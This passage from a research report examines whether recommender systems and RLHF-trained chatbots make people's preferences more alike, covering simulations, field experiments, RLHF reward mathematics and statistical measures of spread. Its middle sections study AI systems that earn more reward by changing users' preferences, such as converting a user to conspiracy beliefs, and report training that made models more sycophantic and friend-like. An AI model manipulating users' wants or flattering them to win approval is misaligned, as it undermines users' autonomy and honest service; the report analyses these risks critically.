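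The same researchers later concluded that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*). They ran a similar simulation with eight recommenders, using data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. Higher adoption again tended to go with more even individual consumption at the end of the two years, especially on Last.fm. But when they held the adoption rate constant and followed users from month to month, individual diversity fell steadily with every recommender.

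This goes too far as a claim about what recommendations cause. Individual diversity fell in much the same way whether simulated users followed recommendations often or rarely, so something else may have caused most of the decline. One possible cause is how these users choose for themselves, since 80% of the items they consider are already popular or familiar. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date is a better test of the recommender's effect, just as comparing people with and without an assistant is better than comparing the same people before and after they use one.

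Overlap between users also depended on the setting. On Amazon, it more than doubled with three of the recommenders as adoption went from none to full. On Last.fm, it rose by at most 15%. The Last.fm data had 366 listeners for 9,254 artists, while the Amazon data had 1,021 shoppers for 1,448 items, so listeners had much more room to differ. Even popular artists gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them.

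### Experiments on real platforms

All these simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) observed people's responses in an experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly assigned some users to see products that "people who viewed this item also viewed", and others to see products that people had also purchased. A control group of 77% of users saw no recommendations.

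Both kinds of recommendation made total views and purchases more concentrated. With recommendations based on purchases, the best-selling subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the top five accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Individuals' purchases did not clearly become less diverse, and people bought across more subcategories. Each of the five best-selling subcategories shared buyers with 52 others on average, up from 36. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that recommendations helped people explore, but that similar people explored in the same direction. Sales of niche products rose, but their market share fell because sales of popular products rose more.

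Only 16,774 people bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, so the experiment is much more informative about total sales than about individuals. It also provides little evidence about the feedback loop because, although the retailer updated the recommender every three days, most of the new data came from people who had seen no recommendations. The experiment mainly shows that even a single pass through the loop can concentrate choices.

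*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) reports the opposite pattern in an experiment on podcast recommendations with about 900,000 Spotify premium users in 17 countries. One group got recommendations based on the music they listened to, and the other got podcasts popular among people of a similar demographic. The music-based recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90%. They reduced the diversity of the average individual's streams by 11.51% but increased diversity across all users by 5.96%. In *Essays on the Design of Online Marketplaces and Platforms*, Holtz adds that different users' podcasts also became less alike.

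The two experiments used different comparisons, which could account for much of the disagreement. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw popular podcasts. Showing everyone in a demographic group the same popular podcasts is itself likely to make them more alike. The Spotify result therefore shows that personalized recommendations can homogenize people less than a popularity list does, but not that people stay as varied as they would with no recommendations.

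The products and algorithms also differed. Online shops do not always concentrate demand. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research on the furniture retailer Wayfair in which recommendations made searches and sales more diverse overall.

### From clicks to conversations

A conversational assistant can create the same loop. Suppose it offers a traveller four hotels, all in the city centre, and records the traveller's choice as a preference for the centre. It is then even more likely to offer central hotels on the next trip. If it also recorded which hotels it had shown, developers could see that all of them were central, so the choice was not evidence of a preference about location.

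Correcting the estimates would be harder for a language model that makes up its own questions and suggestions than for a recommender. A shop or music service has a catalogue and can calculate the probability of recommending each item. The language model has no such list, and if it has never mentioned a campsite to anyone, no weighting of past answers would reveal who wanted one.

An assistant can try to remedy this by asking questions, which a system that relies only on clicks can't do. A single question about science fiction would separate the two film fans who both like drama. The loop could still affect the answer, though, since people tend to answer with whatever comes to mind. Someone who has been shown only dramas for a year may say "drama" and forget to mention anything else.

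Results about behaviour also don't translate directly into results about stated preferences. People can buy the same vitamins for different reasons, or play a podcast every morning and tell an assistant they want something better. What people consume could become more alike while their answers to a questionnaire stayed just as varied. An assistant's questions could also lead people to describe themselves in the same terms while they kept buying different things.

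The simulations provide even less evidence on whether people come to *want* the same things. Chaney and colleagues hold tastes fixed, and so do Castro and colleagues in their repeated model of AI defaults. In Barlacchi and colleagues' model, shoppers can return to a category after a recommendation leads them to buy it, so a recommendation can start a habit, but the model has no separate measure of what shoppers want. By contrast, *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) models users whose preferences change in response to recommendations and to other people in their social network. Winecoff and colleagues describe another simulation in which people like an item more each time they interact with it. In models like these, though, the researchers decide in advance how tastes respond.

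In a field experiment on Spotify, personalized podcast recommendations also affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed. Holtz takes this as a sign that recommendations can influence what people choose on their own. Listeners may have acquired new tastes, or they may have found shows they would always have liked. On the film site MovieLens, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommendations increased consumption by more than exposure alone would. If a recommendation changes what people believe about a film, even an accurate record of how they respond to recommendations doesn't show what they would have chosen without any.

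Weighting can't correct for preferences that the recommendations themselves change. Suppose the share of listeners who like the history podcast rises from 60% to 70% because the app keeps showing it to them. Correctly weighted data would accurately show the 70%, but not that the share would have stayed at 60% without the app. Rewarding a system for plays would also reward it for causing this change.

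## Training on preferences the system may have changed

Like the podcast app, a chatbot trained with RLHF can end up learning from judgements that its own earlier answers have shaped. But its answers can also become more alike while everyone's tastes stay the same, because of how training combines people's judgements. Researchers can detect this loss of variety by comparing the model's answers with the judgements it learned from, but they have to study the people themselves to find out whether their tastes have changed.

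### How 60% of people can get 98% of the answers

Once developers have a reward model, they typically train the language model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. If training finds the best possible solution, the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

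$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer a museum to a hike, and the reference model recommends each half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the museum's score is $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41, higher than the hike's. The trained model's odds of recommending the museum are therefore $(60/40)^{1/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Share of answers recommending the museum | Variance of the answers |
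|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.02 |

With no penalty, the museum would get 100% of the answers even if only 51% of people preferred it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. People may have almost no preference between them, but the trained model will use the same one nearly every time. Only the ratio of the scores to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

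*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on a different cause, the reference model. It uses the term "preference collapse" for cases in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. In the museum example with $\beta$ = 1, if the reference model recommended the museum 90% of the time, the trained model would recommend it 93% of the time. If the reference model instead recommended the hike 90% of the time, the trained model would recommend the museum only 14% of the time, although most people prefer it. This happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. And if the reference model never recommends hikes, the trained model won't either, however high the reward model scores them.

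A smaller $\beta$ weakens the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority's. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the model that started out recommending hikes would recommend the museum 86.5% of the time.

The penalty can also protect variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, on planning tasks, outputs became steadily less diverse without a KL penalty, while the penalty preserved some of the original model's diversity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small $\beta$ will concentrate a model on ever fewer valid answers when the model can't represent the ideal mix. But some kinds of training need not cause collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models gave answers more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning on examples could correct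 either too little or too much variety.

### A penalty that preserves the split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, which is larger for answers the model rarely gives. Its average is the entropy of the model's answers. With two answers, the model now chooses the share $p$ of museum recommendations that maximizes

$$p\,\ln\!\left(\tfrac{60}{40}\right)-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

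The maximum is where $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{60}{40}$, so $p$ is 60%, the same as the share of people. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only bonus that reproduces the reward model's preferences in general, apart from added terms that don't affect the result.

On its own, the bonus made the small model OPT-1.3B write unnatural text. Its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. This happened because the bonus encourages the model to spread its answers over all possible strings of words, and vastly more of these are meaningless than meaningful. A restricted version therefore applies the bonus only to replies to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. With $\beta$ = 1, this version reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B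 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, both of which are now long outdated.

A closer match did not clearly make the outputs more varied. In all nine settings that Xiao and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, the outputs had lower entropy than with standard RLHF. The replies were also much longer, which makes the entropies hard to compare.

The method matches the probabilities of exact texts, which can differ greatly from the probabilities of the opinions those texts express. Suppose the reference model recommends the museum and the hike equally often, but words the museum recommendation in 1,000 equally likely ways and the hike recommendation in only one. Each museum text is then 1,000 times less likely than the hike text, so comparing the two makes the reference model look extremely biased toward the hike. Standard RLHF with $\beta$ = 1 would still recommend the museum 60% of the time. The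 matching bonus would make each museum text 1.5 times as likely as the hike text, so the museum would get 99.9% of the recommendations.

This also complicates the evidence for collapse in real models. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of replies, the reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one reply, while the reward model assigned more even probabilities. They suggest this may be because the replies differed in length, since a longer text is usually less probable. If so, the lopsided probabilities needn't mean an opinion had been lost from the model.

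Even a model whose recommendations perfectly match the overall split in people's preferences can give fewer people what they prefer than a model that recommends the most popular option to everyone. If 60% of people prefer the museum, and the model recommends it to a random 60% and the alternative to the rest, only 52% get the recommendation they prefer, compared with 60% if it recommends the museum to everyone.

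### When it pays to change someone

So far, this report has assumed that people's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that can change them. In the model, each person has a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can score well in one state and badly in another. The AI's actions can affect both the world and the person's state, so developers have to decide which state's reward function to use when evaluating those actions.

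Their main example is Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to see any. If the AI shows him some, he scores this at −100 but becomes a believer, and he then scores each further showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at each of $H$ steps scores $-100+100(H-1)$ in total, which is positive from three steps onwards.

| Whose judgement counts | Sum to maximize | Best policy for the AI |
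|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Convert him if there are at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Convert him even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Leave him alone, unless he was already a believer |

Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time resemble the first row because they count each click when it happens, regardless of what led the user to click.

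Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. The comparison is loose because standard RLHF usually scores one answer at a time, and the paid raters are often not the people who will use the model. This setup rewards a model for winning over raters in the moment, but not directly for changing what users want over months. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF under an objective that ignores the future.

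The objective in the third row resembles learning someone's preferences once and then optimizing for them. Under this objective, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI should keep him one, and should convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may sincerely say that he wants more of the same. The objective also doesn't always leave people as they were. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the AI encourages him, but he turns out to hate life as a poet.

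The researchers prove a result for the moment-by-moment objective in a simple case, with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the AI can get a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could otherwise, changing them is the best policy over a long enough period, because the initial loss happens only once. Suppose a traveller's trips would score 7 out of 10 with their present tastes and 8 with new ones, and the change causes a one-time loss of 20 points in dissatisfaction. Changing the traveller's tastes gives a higher total score if they take more than 20 trips.

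Shortening the period can remove this incentive but create others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later, and a system rewarded only for today's clicks isn't penalized for that loss. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing the AI to act only when every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

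### From influence to sameness

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's reward function changes with and without the AI's intervention. This is a comparison for one person at a time, and it says nothing about whether people end up more alike. The argument that they will has several premises:

1. Training rewards the system for people's later approval, such as their clicks or ratings.
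2. The system can change what people want, and not only what they report. (By contrast, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's answers while the goal behind them stayed the same.)
3. Some preferences are easier for the system to satisfy than others, so people who hold them give more approval.
4. The extra approval outweighs the cost of changing people, and training finds a way to change them.

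If all four hold, the system will move people towards preferences that are easier for it to satisfy. To conclude that people will become more alike, one more premise is necessary:

5. The easiest preferences to satisfy are the same for everyone.

The five holidaymakers who wanted 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 hours of planned activity a day show why. In each row below, the system moves everyone halfway to whatever is easiest to satisfy. In the last row, the person in the middle stays put because the two extremes are equally far away:

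| What is easiest to satisfy | Hours wanted afterwards | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours, for everyone | 2.5, 3.5, 5, 6.5, 7.5 | 3.4 |
| What each person already wants | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 13.6 |
| The nearest extreme | 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | 16.4 |

The first row is plausible for a system that makes good five-hour plans and poor plans of every other kind. The two effects of RLHF could combine here. If training has left a model recommending museums 98% of the time, people who like museums are the easiest to please, and a system rewarded for approval over a long period would earn more reward by turning hikers into museum-goers. Aggregation would then supply the fifth premise.

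A system that adapts to each user could produce the second row instead. It may get the most approval by agreeing with people, and would then tell two users with opposite opinions that each of them is right. Reward lock-in also preserves differences if people differed when the system learned their preferences. The third row could occur if strong preferences are easier to predict, and therefore to satisfy, than moderate ones.

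*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the results, until people converge on beliefs that may be false. The study looked for signs of convergence in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions were released. Unlike most of the research here, it measures variety in what people write. But a new version may attract different users or encourage different uses, and either could change the messages without changing anyone's beliefs. Messages to a chatbot are also poor evidence of preferences, since someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet reveals little about what they value.

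### The same people two years later

A more direct test is to go back to people after they have used AI for some time. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset in 2023. The returning participants lived in 52 countries. Between the two studies, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and by the second, only 2.1% had never used one.

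In 2023, participants wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. When the researchers showed them these statements in 2025, 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence against a large change, but the old statement was also a default that people could keep by clicking "agree", and seeing it reminded them of what they had once thought. Asking them to write a new statement without seeing the old one would have been a harder test.

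The data on edits are less reassuring, because 46.8% of participants changed the statement when given the option. The edits averaged 121 changed characters. Kirk and colleagues describe this as small, but it is about the length of a sentence, and the statement might have had only two sentences.

The study did not test whether the statements became more alike. The researchers grouped the preferences in the statements by theme, and only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. The variance in whether participants expressed this wish hardly changed, from 0.244 to 0.250. The study also had no comparison group of people who had avoided AI, and such a group would have been hard to find by 2025. The statements were only about AI, so people's other tastes could have converged without affecting them.

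The experiment also tested how much a model gains from having information about individual users. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The second was further trained on all the PRISM ratings pooled. The third was trained on the same ratings but also stored a set of numbers for each user. The fourth had a written description of the user in its prompt.

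| Model | Average rating compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 22.0% |
| Pooled training | +4.33 | 28.5% |
| Individual training | +5.78 | 31.8% |
| Description in the prompt | −3.61 | 17.7% |

Individual training therefore raised ratings only about 1.5 points above the pooled model's. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the individually trained and pooled models did not clearly differ in how often they came first.

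The gain may be small because the method learned little about each person, rather than because people want much the same thing. It had fewer than 50 ratings per user on average, all two years old, and some were probably unreliable. The ratings were for short replies from models that may have left out the alternatives people cared about most. The pooled model could also already adapt to people to some extent, because they asked about different things. Whatever the reason, a developer who sees such a small gain may give everyone the pooled model.

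Both kinds of training also changed the style of the replies. On scales from 1 to 10, an AI judge rated the trained models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 points higher for "relationship-seeking" (acting like a friend instead of a tool). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both, even after the researchers adjusted for length. This fits the premise that training rewards whatever wins approval. The effect on variety could go either way, because the models use the same ingratiating manner with everyone but agree with each person's different opinions.

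Developers can also lose variety in preference data by replacing people with simulated users. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, now an old model, playing each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the real participants, but they differed far less from one another. Even when GPT-4o saw a participant's conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Training on such feedback would narrow the range of preferences a model learns from, whether or not real people's tastes had changed.

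### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to an AI chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot kept no information about a third of them, had access to earlier conversations with another third, and had a profile of the rest based on a long questionnaire.

Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but personalization made no clear difference to these trends. It did affect some other attitudes, including comfort with asking human experts for advice. By the end, people whose chatbot had a profile of them rated this comfort 0.30 points higher on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the other two groups. Every group used AI, so the study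 can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

The researchers did not treat spread as an outcome. They had asked participants about their moral and personal values, but only before the study, so nobody can tell whether these converged. For attitudes to the chatbot, a rough estimate is possible from their statistical models, which give each person a starting level and a rate of change. If the starting levels have variance $\sigma_0^2$, the rates have variance $\sigma_1^2$ and the covariance between them is $c$, the variance across people at session $t$ is

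$$\sigma_0^2+2tc+t^2\sigma_1^2$$

For closeness, the three values are 4.77, 0.12 and −0.14. Assuming the researchers numbered the sessions 1 to 5, the variance rose from about 4.6 to 6.4. People felt closer to the chatbot on average but differed more in how close they felt. The same calculation gives no change for usefulness and a small fall, from about 1.2 to 1.0, for willingness to act on the chatbot's advice. That fall may be due to rounding in the published figures.

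### A month of daily conversations

People's choice of whom to confide in also changed in a longer study by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, carried out with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, randomly assigned to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, they answered two separate questions, whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

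Shi and colleagues did not report a measure of spread either, but for a yes-or-no answer the percentages are enough to calculate it:

| Conversation topic | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 0.16 | 0.15 |

People who had personal conversations moved towards AI and became more divided about it, because they were moving away from a majority view.

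In two shorter experiments in the same article, 944 people spent five minutes telling a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a human stranger, about a recent emotional experience. Most participants had initially wanted an AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The variance was 0.21 in the AI group and 0.25 in the human group, a ratio of about 0.85, so talking to an AI made people more alike than talking to a human did. In the month-long study, a shift in the same direction had made people less alike.

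The researchers excluded many of the 2,539 people who had enrolled because they missed sessions or surveys, so the month-long results apply to people who kept up the habit. The results also reflect whom people said they would turn to, not whom they actually turned to.

Neither this study nor the five-day one varied the rewards used to train the chatbot, so they are evidence that using AI can change what people say they want, but not that training rewards a model for changing it. Training could still contribute to such changes. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made models more flattering and more like a friend. In the month-long study, people were more likely to end up choosing AI if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection, even after accounting for their initial preference. This association could also arise because people who were already warming to AI confided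 in it more and received more sympathy in return.

The fifth premise is also plausible for the choice of confidant. A chatbot can't supply a friend or a therapist, but it is always available itself. It can therefore satisfy users most easily if they prefer talking to a chatbot, and this is true of all users, however much they differ in what they want to talk about.

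## How homogenization could be measured

Few of the studies so far set out to measure whether people became more alike. To test this, researchers first have to choose a statistic, and the common ones can give conflicting results for the same people.

### Measures of spread

The variance ratio needs a numerical scale. If the five holidaymakers from earlier all move halfway towards 5 hours of planned activity a day, the variance falls from 13.6 to 3.4, so the ratio is 0.25.

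Travel plans and essays have no such scale, but researchers can still measure how far apart any two of them are and average this over all pairs of people:

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

For the holidaymakers, $d$ is the difference in hours, and the average falls from 5.2 to 2.6. For texts, $d$ is usually one minus their similarity score.

Entropy suits answers that fall into categories. If $p_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$, then

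$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally popular answers that would produce the same entropy. If 100 travellers divide evenly among a museum, a hike, a beach and a spa, the effective number is 4. If 70 choose the museum and 10 choose each of the others, it is 2.6.

These measures give different verdicts on the holidaymakers, treating each number of hours as a separate answer:

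| Hours wanted | Variance | Mean pairwise distance | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 2.5, 3.5, 5, 6.5, 7.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 5, 9, 9 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 20 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

The effective number misses the convergence in the second row because there are still five different answers. Distance has the same weakness as variance when people pair off. It barely falls in the third row and rises in the fourth. Howes and Chapman (2024) warn in *Understanding variability*, a guide to comparing variances in medical trials, that a ratio of one can hide changes that cancel out.

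The effective number also depends on how the researcher groups answers, and it falls if "museum" and "gallery" count as one. It tends to come out too low in small samples, which miss rare answers. In samples of 50 people from a population that divides evenly among four answers, it averages about 3.9 instead of 4.

None of these measures shows which people have converged. For that, researchers can apply the law of total variance to groups such as countries. If group $g$ has population share $w_g$, mean $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$, the part between groups and the part within them add up to the total:

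$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\mu)^2+\sum_g w_g\sigma_g^2$$

Suppose three Indian travellers want 1, 3 and 5 hours of planned activity and three American travellers want 5, 7 and 9. The variance is 6.67, of which 4 is between the countries and 2.67 is within them. An assistant that moved both countries' averages to 5 would remove the variance between countries and could leave the variance within them unchanged. If it instead gave all travellers their own country's average, only the variance between countries would remain. This calculation covers only the groups that researchers recorded, so it could miss an assistant bringing parents' wishes closer to other people's without changing the difference between countries.

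### Which differences to count

Burtch (2026) applies two of these ideas to computer code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*. The study covers 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so differences between their programs reflect how they chose to solve it.

Many of the programs set a random seed, a number that makes a calculation involving chance repeatable. Programmers generally treat the choice of number as unimportant, and 42 was already popular because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. Its share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release, and it rose about 0.9 points a month faster afterwards.

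To find out whether the convergence went further, Burtch compared the programs in two ways. The first used the literal text, such as the names of variables and functions, with the seeds masked. The second used a model trained to find code that does similar things, even when the wording differs. In a check with made-up programs, the first method grouped programs that shared names but used different approaches, while the second grouped programs that used the same approach under different names.

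Burtch then calculated the mean pairwise distance and the "effective rank" within each contest. The effective rank applies the entropy formula to the directions in which programs differ, with $p_k$ now the share of the variance along direction $k$. If travellers differ equally in budget and in how active they want to be, and the two are unrelated, the effective rank is 2. If budget accounts for 90% of the variance, the effective rank is 1.4. It doesn't change if everyone moves halfway to the average on both traits, so it can't replace a measure of distance.

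After ChatGPT's release, the wording of the programs became more alike on both measures, while the approaches showed no clear change on either. Most of the convergence was in routine matters such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine-learning algorithm didn't converge. Burtch suggests that people tell an AI which algorithm they want and leave the rest to it, so only the choices they delegate converge.

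The evidence on approach is stronger for effective rank than for distance. For distance, the 95% confidence interval for the change in trend runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006 a month, which does not rule out the −0.0017 found for wording. Burtch also estimated how much of each contest's code came from AI. An increase of ten percentage points was associated with a fall of 0.017 in the distance between wordings and 0.009 in the distance between approaches. These falls are 2.2% and 1.6% of their starting levels, so they are closer in relative terms. People also chose whether to use AI and whether to publish their code.

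The choice of what to compare also matters. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared functions within each of 50 long-lived software projects, using versions from 2021, 2024 and 2026. The functions became less similar in the Java projects, both in wording and in what they did, and similarity didn't clearly change in the Python projects. Burtch, by contrast, compared different people's solutions to the same problem. A project can become more varied internally while coming to resemble other projects.

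For preferences, the equivalent levels are the words people use, the option they pick and the reason they give. Two travellers may both ask for "authentic" food but want different restaurants, or describe their tastes differently but book the same one. Combining levels or conditions into one score can hide changes. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays under three instructions. Two of the instructions cut the variance in depth of argument by about half and the third increased it by 89%, so the average effect was close to zero.

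### When better measurement looks like homogenization

Even with the right level and the right statistic, answers can become less spread out just because they contain less error, as an earlier example showed. If $x$ is what a person wants and $e$ is an error unrelated to it, the answer is $y=x+e$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(e)$$

Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, uses this model to study survey answers. The trouble comes when two methods of elicitation have different amounts of error:

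| | True variance | Error variance | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** form | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **Case 1:** assistant | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Case 2:** form | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Case 2:** assistant | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the first case, the variance ratio is 0.56, which looks like strong homogenization, but people's preferences differ as much as before. In the second case, the assistant has halved the real differences in preferences, but the ratio is 1, which looks like no homogenization.

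The table's first case could easily happen. A standard way to reduce error is to average the answers to several questions about the same thing, as Ansolabehere proposes in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*. If each answer has an independent error variance of 5, the average of five answers has an error variance of 1. An assistant that asked five questions where a form asked one would produce the first case without influencing anybody. The second case could arise if an assistant pulled people towards its suggestions while a rambling conversation left some of them confused about what they had agreed to.

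Error can account for most of the observed spread in measured preferences. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) measured how strongly each of 1,911 people preferred hiring processes that involved a human, based on eight choices per person. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.30. In a simulation where everyone had the same preference, chance alone produced a standard deviation of 0.27, so about 81% of the variance would have appeared even if nobody differed.

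### Asking more than once

If people answer the same question twice, their errors should differ but their preferences should not. The covariance of the two answers then equals the true variance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x+e_1,\;x+e_2)=\operatorname{Var}(x)$$

In the first case, the covariance would be 4 for both the form and the assistant, which correctly indicates no homogenization. In the second, it would be 4 for the form and 2 for the assistant. Researchers should therefore compare the groups' covariances as well as their variances.

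A similar calculation works for yes-or-no answers. Suppose each person says yes with some probability of their own, and a share $\Delta$ of people change their answer when asked again. If the overall share who say yes is $\bar p$, the variance in people's probabilities is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)-\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. With an even split between the options, the observed variance is 0.25, and by the formula, only 0.135 of it comes from lasting differences between people.

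Jenke and King argue that much of this inconsistency comes from people rather than from badly written questions. They told participants that one of two candidates had a three in four chance of being better for them, then asked for a vote in each of four contests. Choosing that candidate every time gives the best odds, but 45% of participants mixed their votes. They also found that rewording four survey questions to follow best practice made no clear difference to how often people changed their answers. If they are right, an assistant that only improves the wording of its questions may reduce error less than in the first case.

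Asking people the same question again separates their preferences from errors only under certain conditions, and Jenke and King point out that these conflict. Nothing relevant can have changed between the two answers, which favours asking again soon, but people must also have forgotten their first answer, which favours waiting. If people drop out during the wait, those who remain may be unusually consistent. In one of the datasets that Alwin uses, researchers tried to reinterview 315 people and got three complete interviews from 195.

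Memory could hide homogenization completely. In the second case above, suppose the assistant's users have an error variance of 3 but repeat part of their error because they remember what they said. If the repeated part has a variance of 2, the covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, the same as for the form. Jenke and King put several other questions between the two identical ones, a method from an earlier study in which none of 9,472 people mentioned seeing a question twice. That is encouraging, but someone who has spent ten minutes telling an assistant about a holiday is more likely to remember.

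When preferences change between interviews, two answers aren't enough, but three can help. Alwin describes a method that uses the correlations between them:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that is true variance. If answers correlate at 0.6 from each interview to the next and at 0.45 from the first to the third, the reliability is (0.6 × 0.6)/0.45, or 0.8. Any inconsistency not due to measurement error comes from people changing their minds. In Converse's interviews, voters' first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did, so the formula implies that their views were perfectly stable and all the inconsistency was error. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen similarly attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions.

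The method assumes that people's next change doesn't depend on where they were two interviews ago. An assistant with a temporary effect would violate it. Suppose people answer questions before a session, right after it and a month later, and by the last interview have returned to their old views. Their first and third answers will match closely, and the formula will count the temporary change as error.

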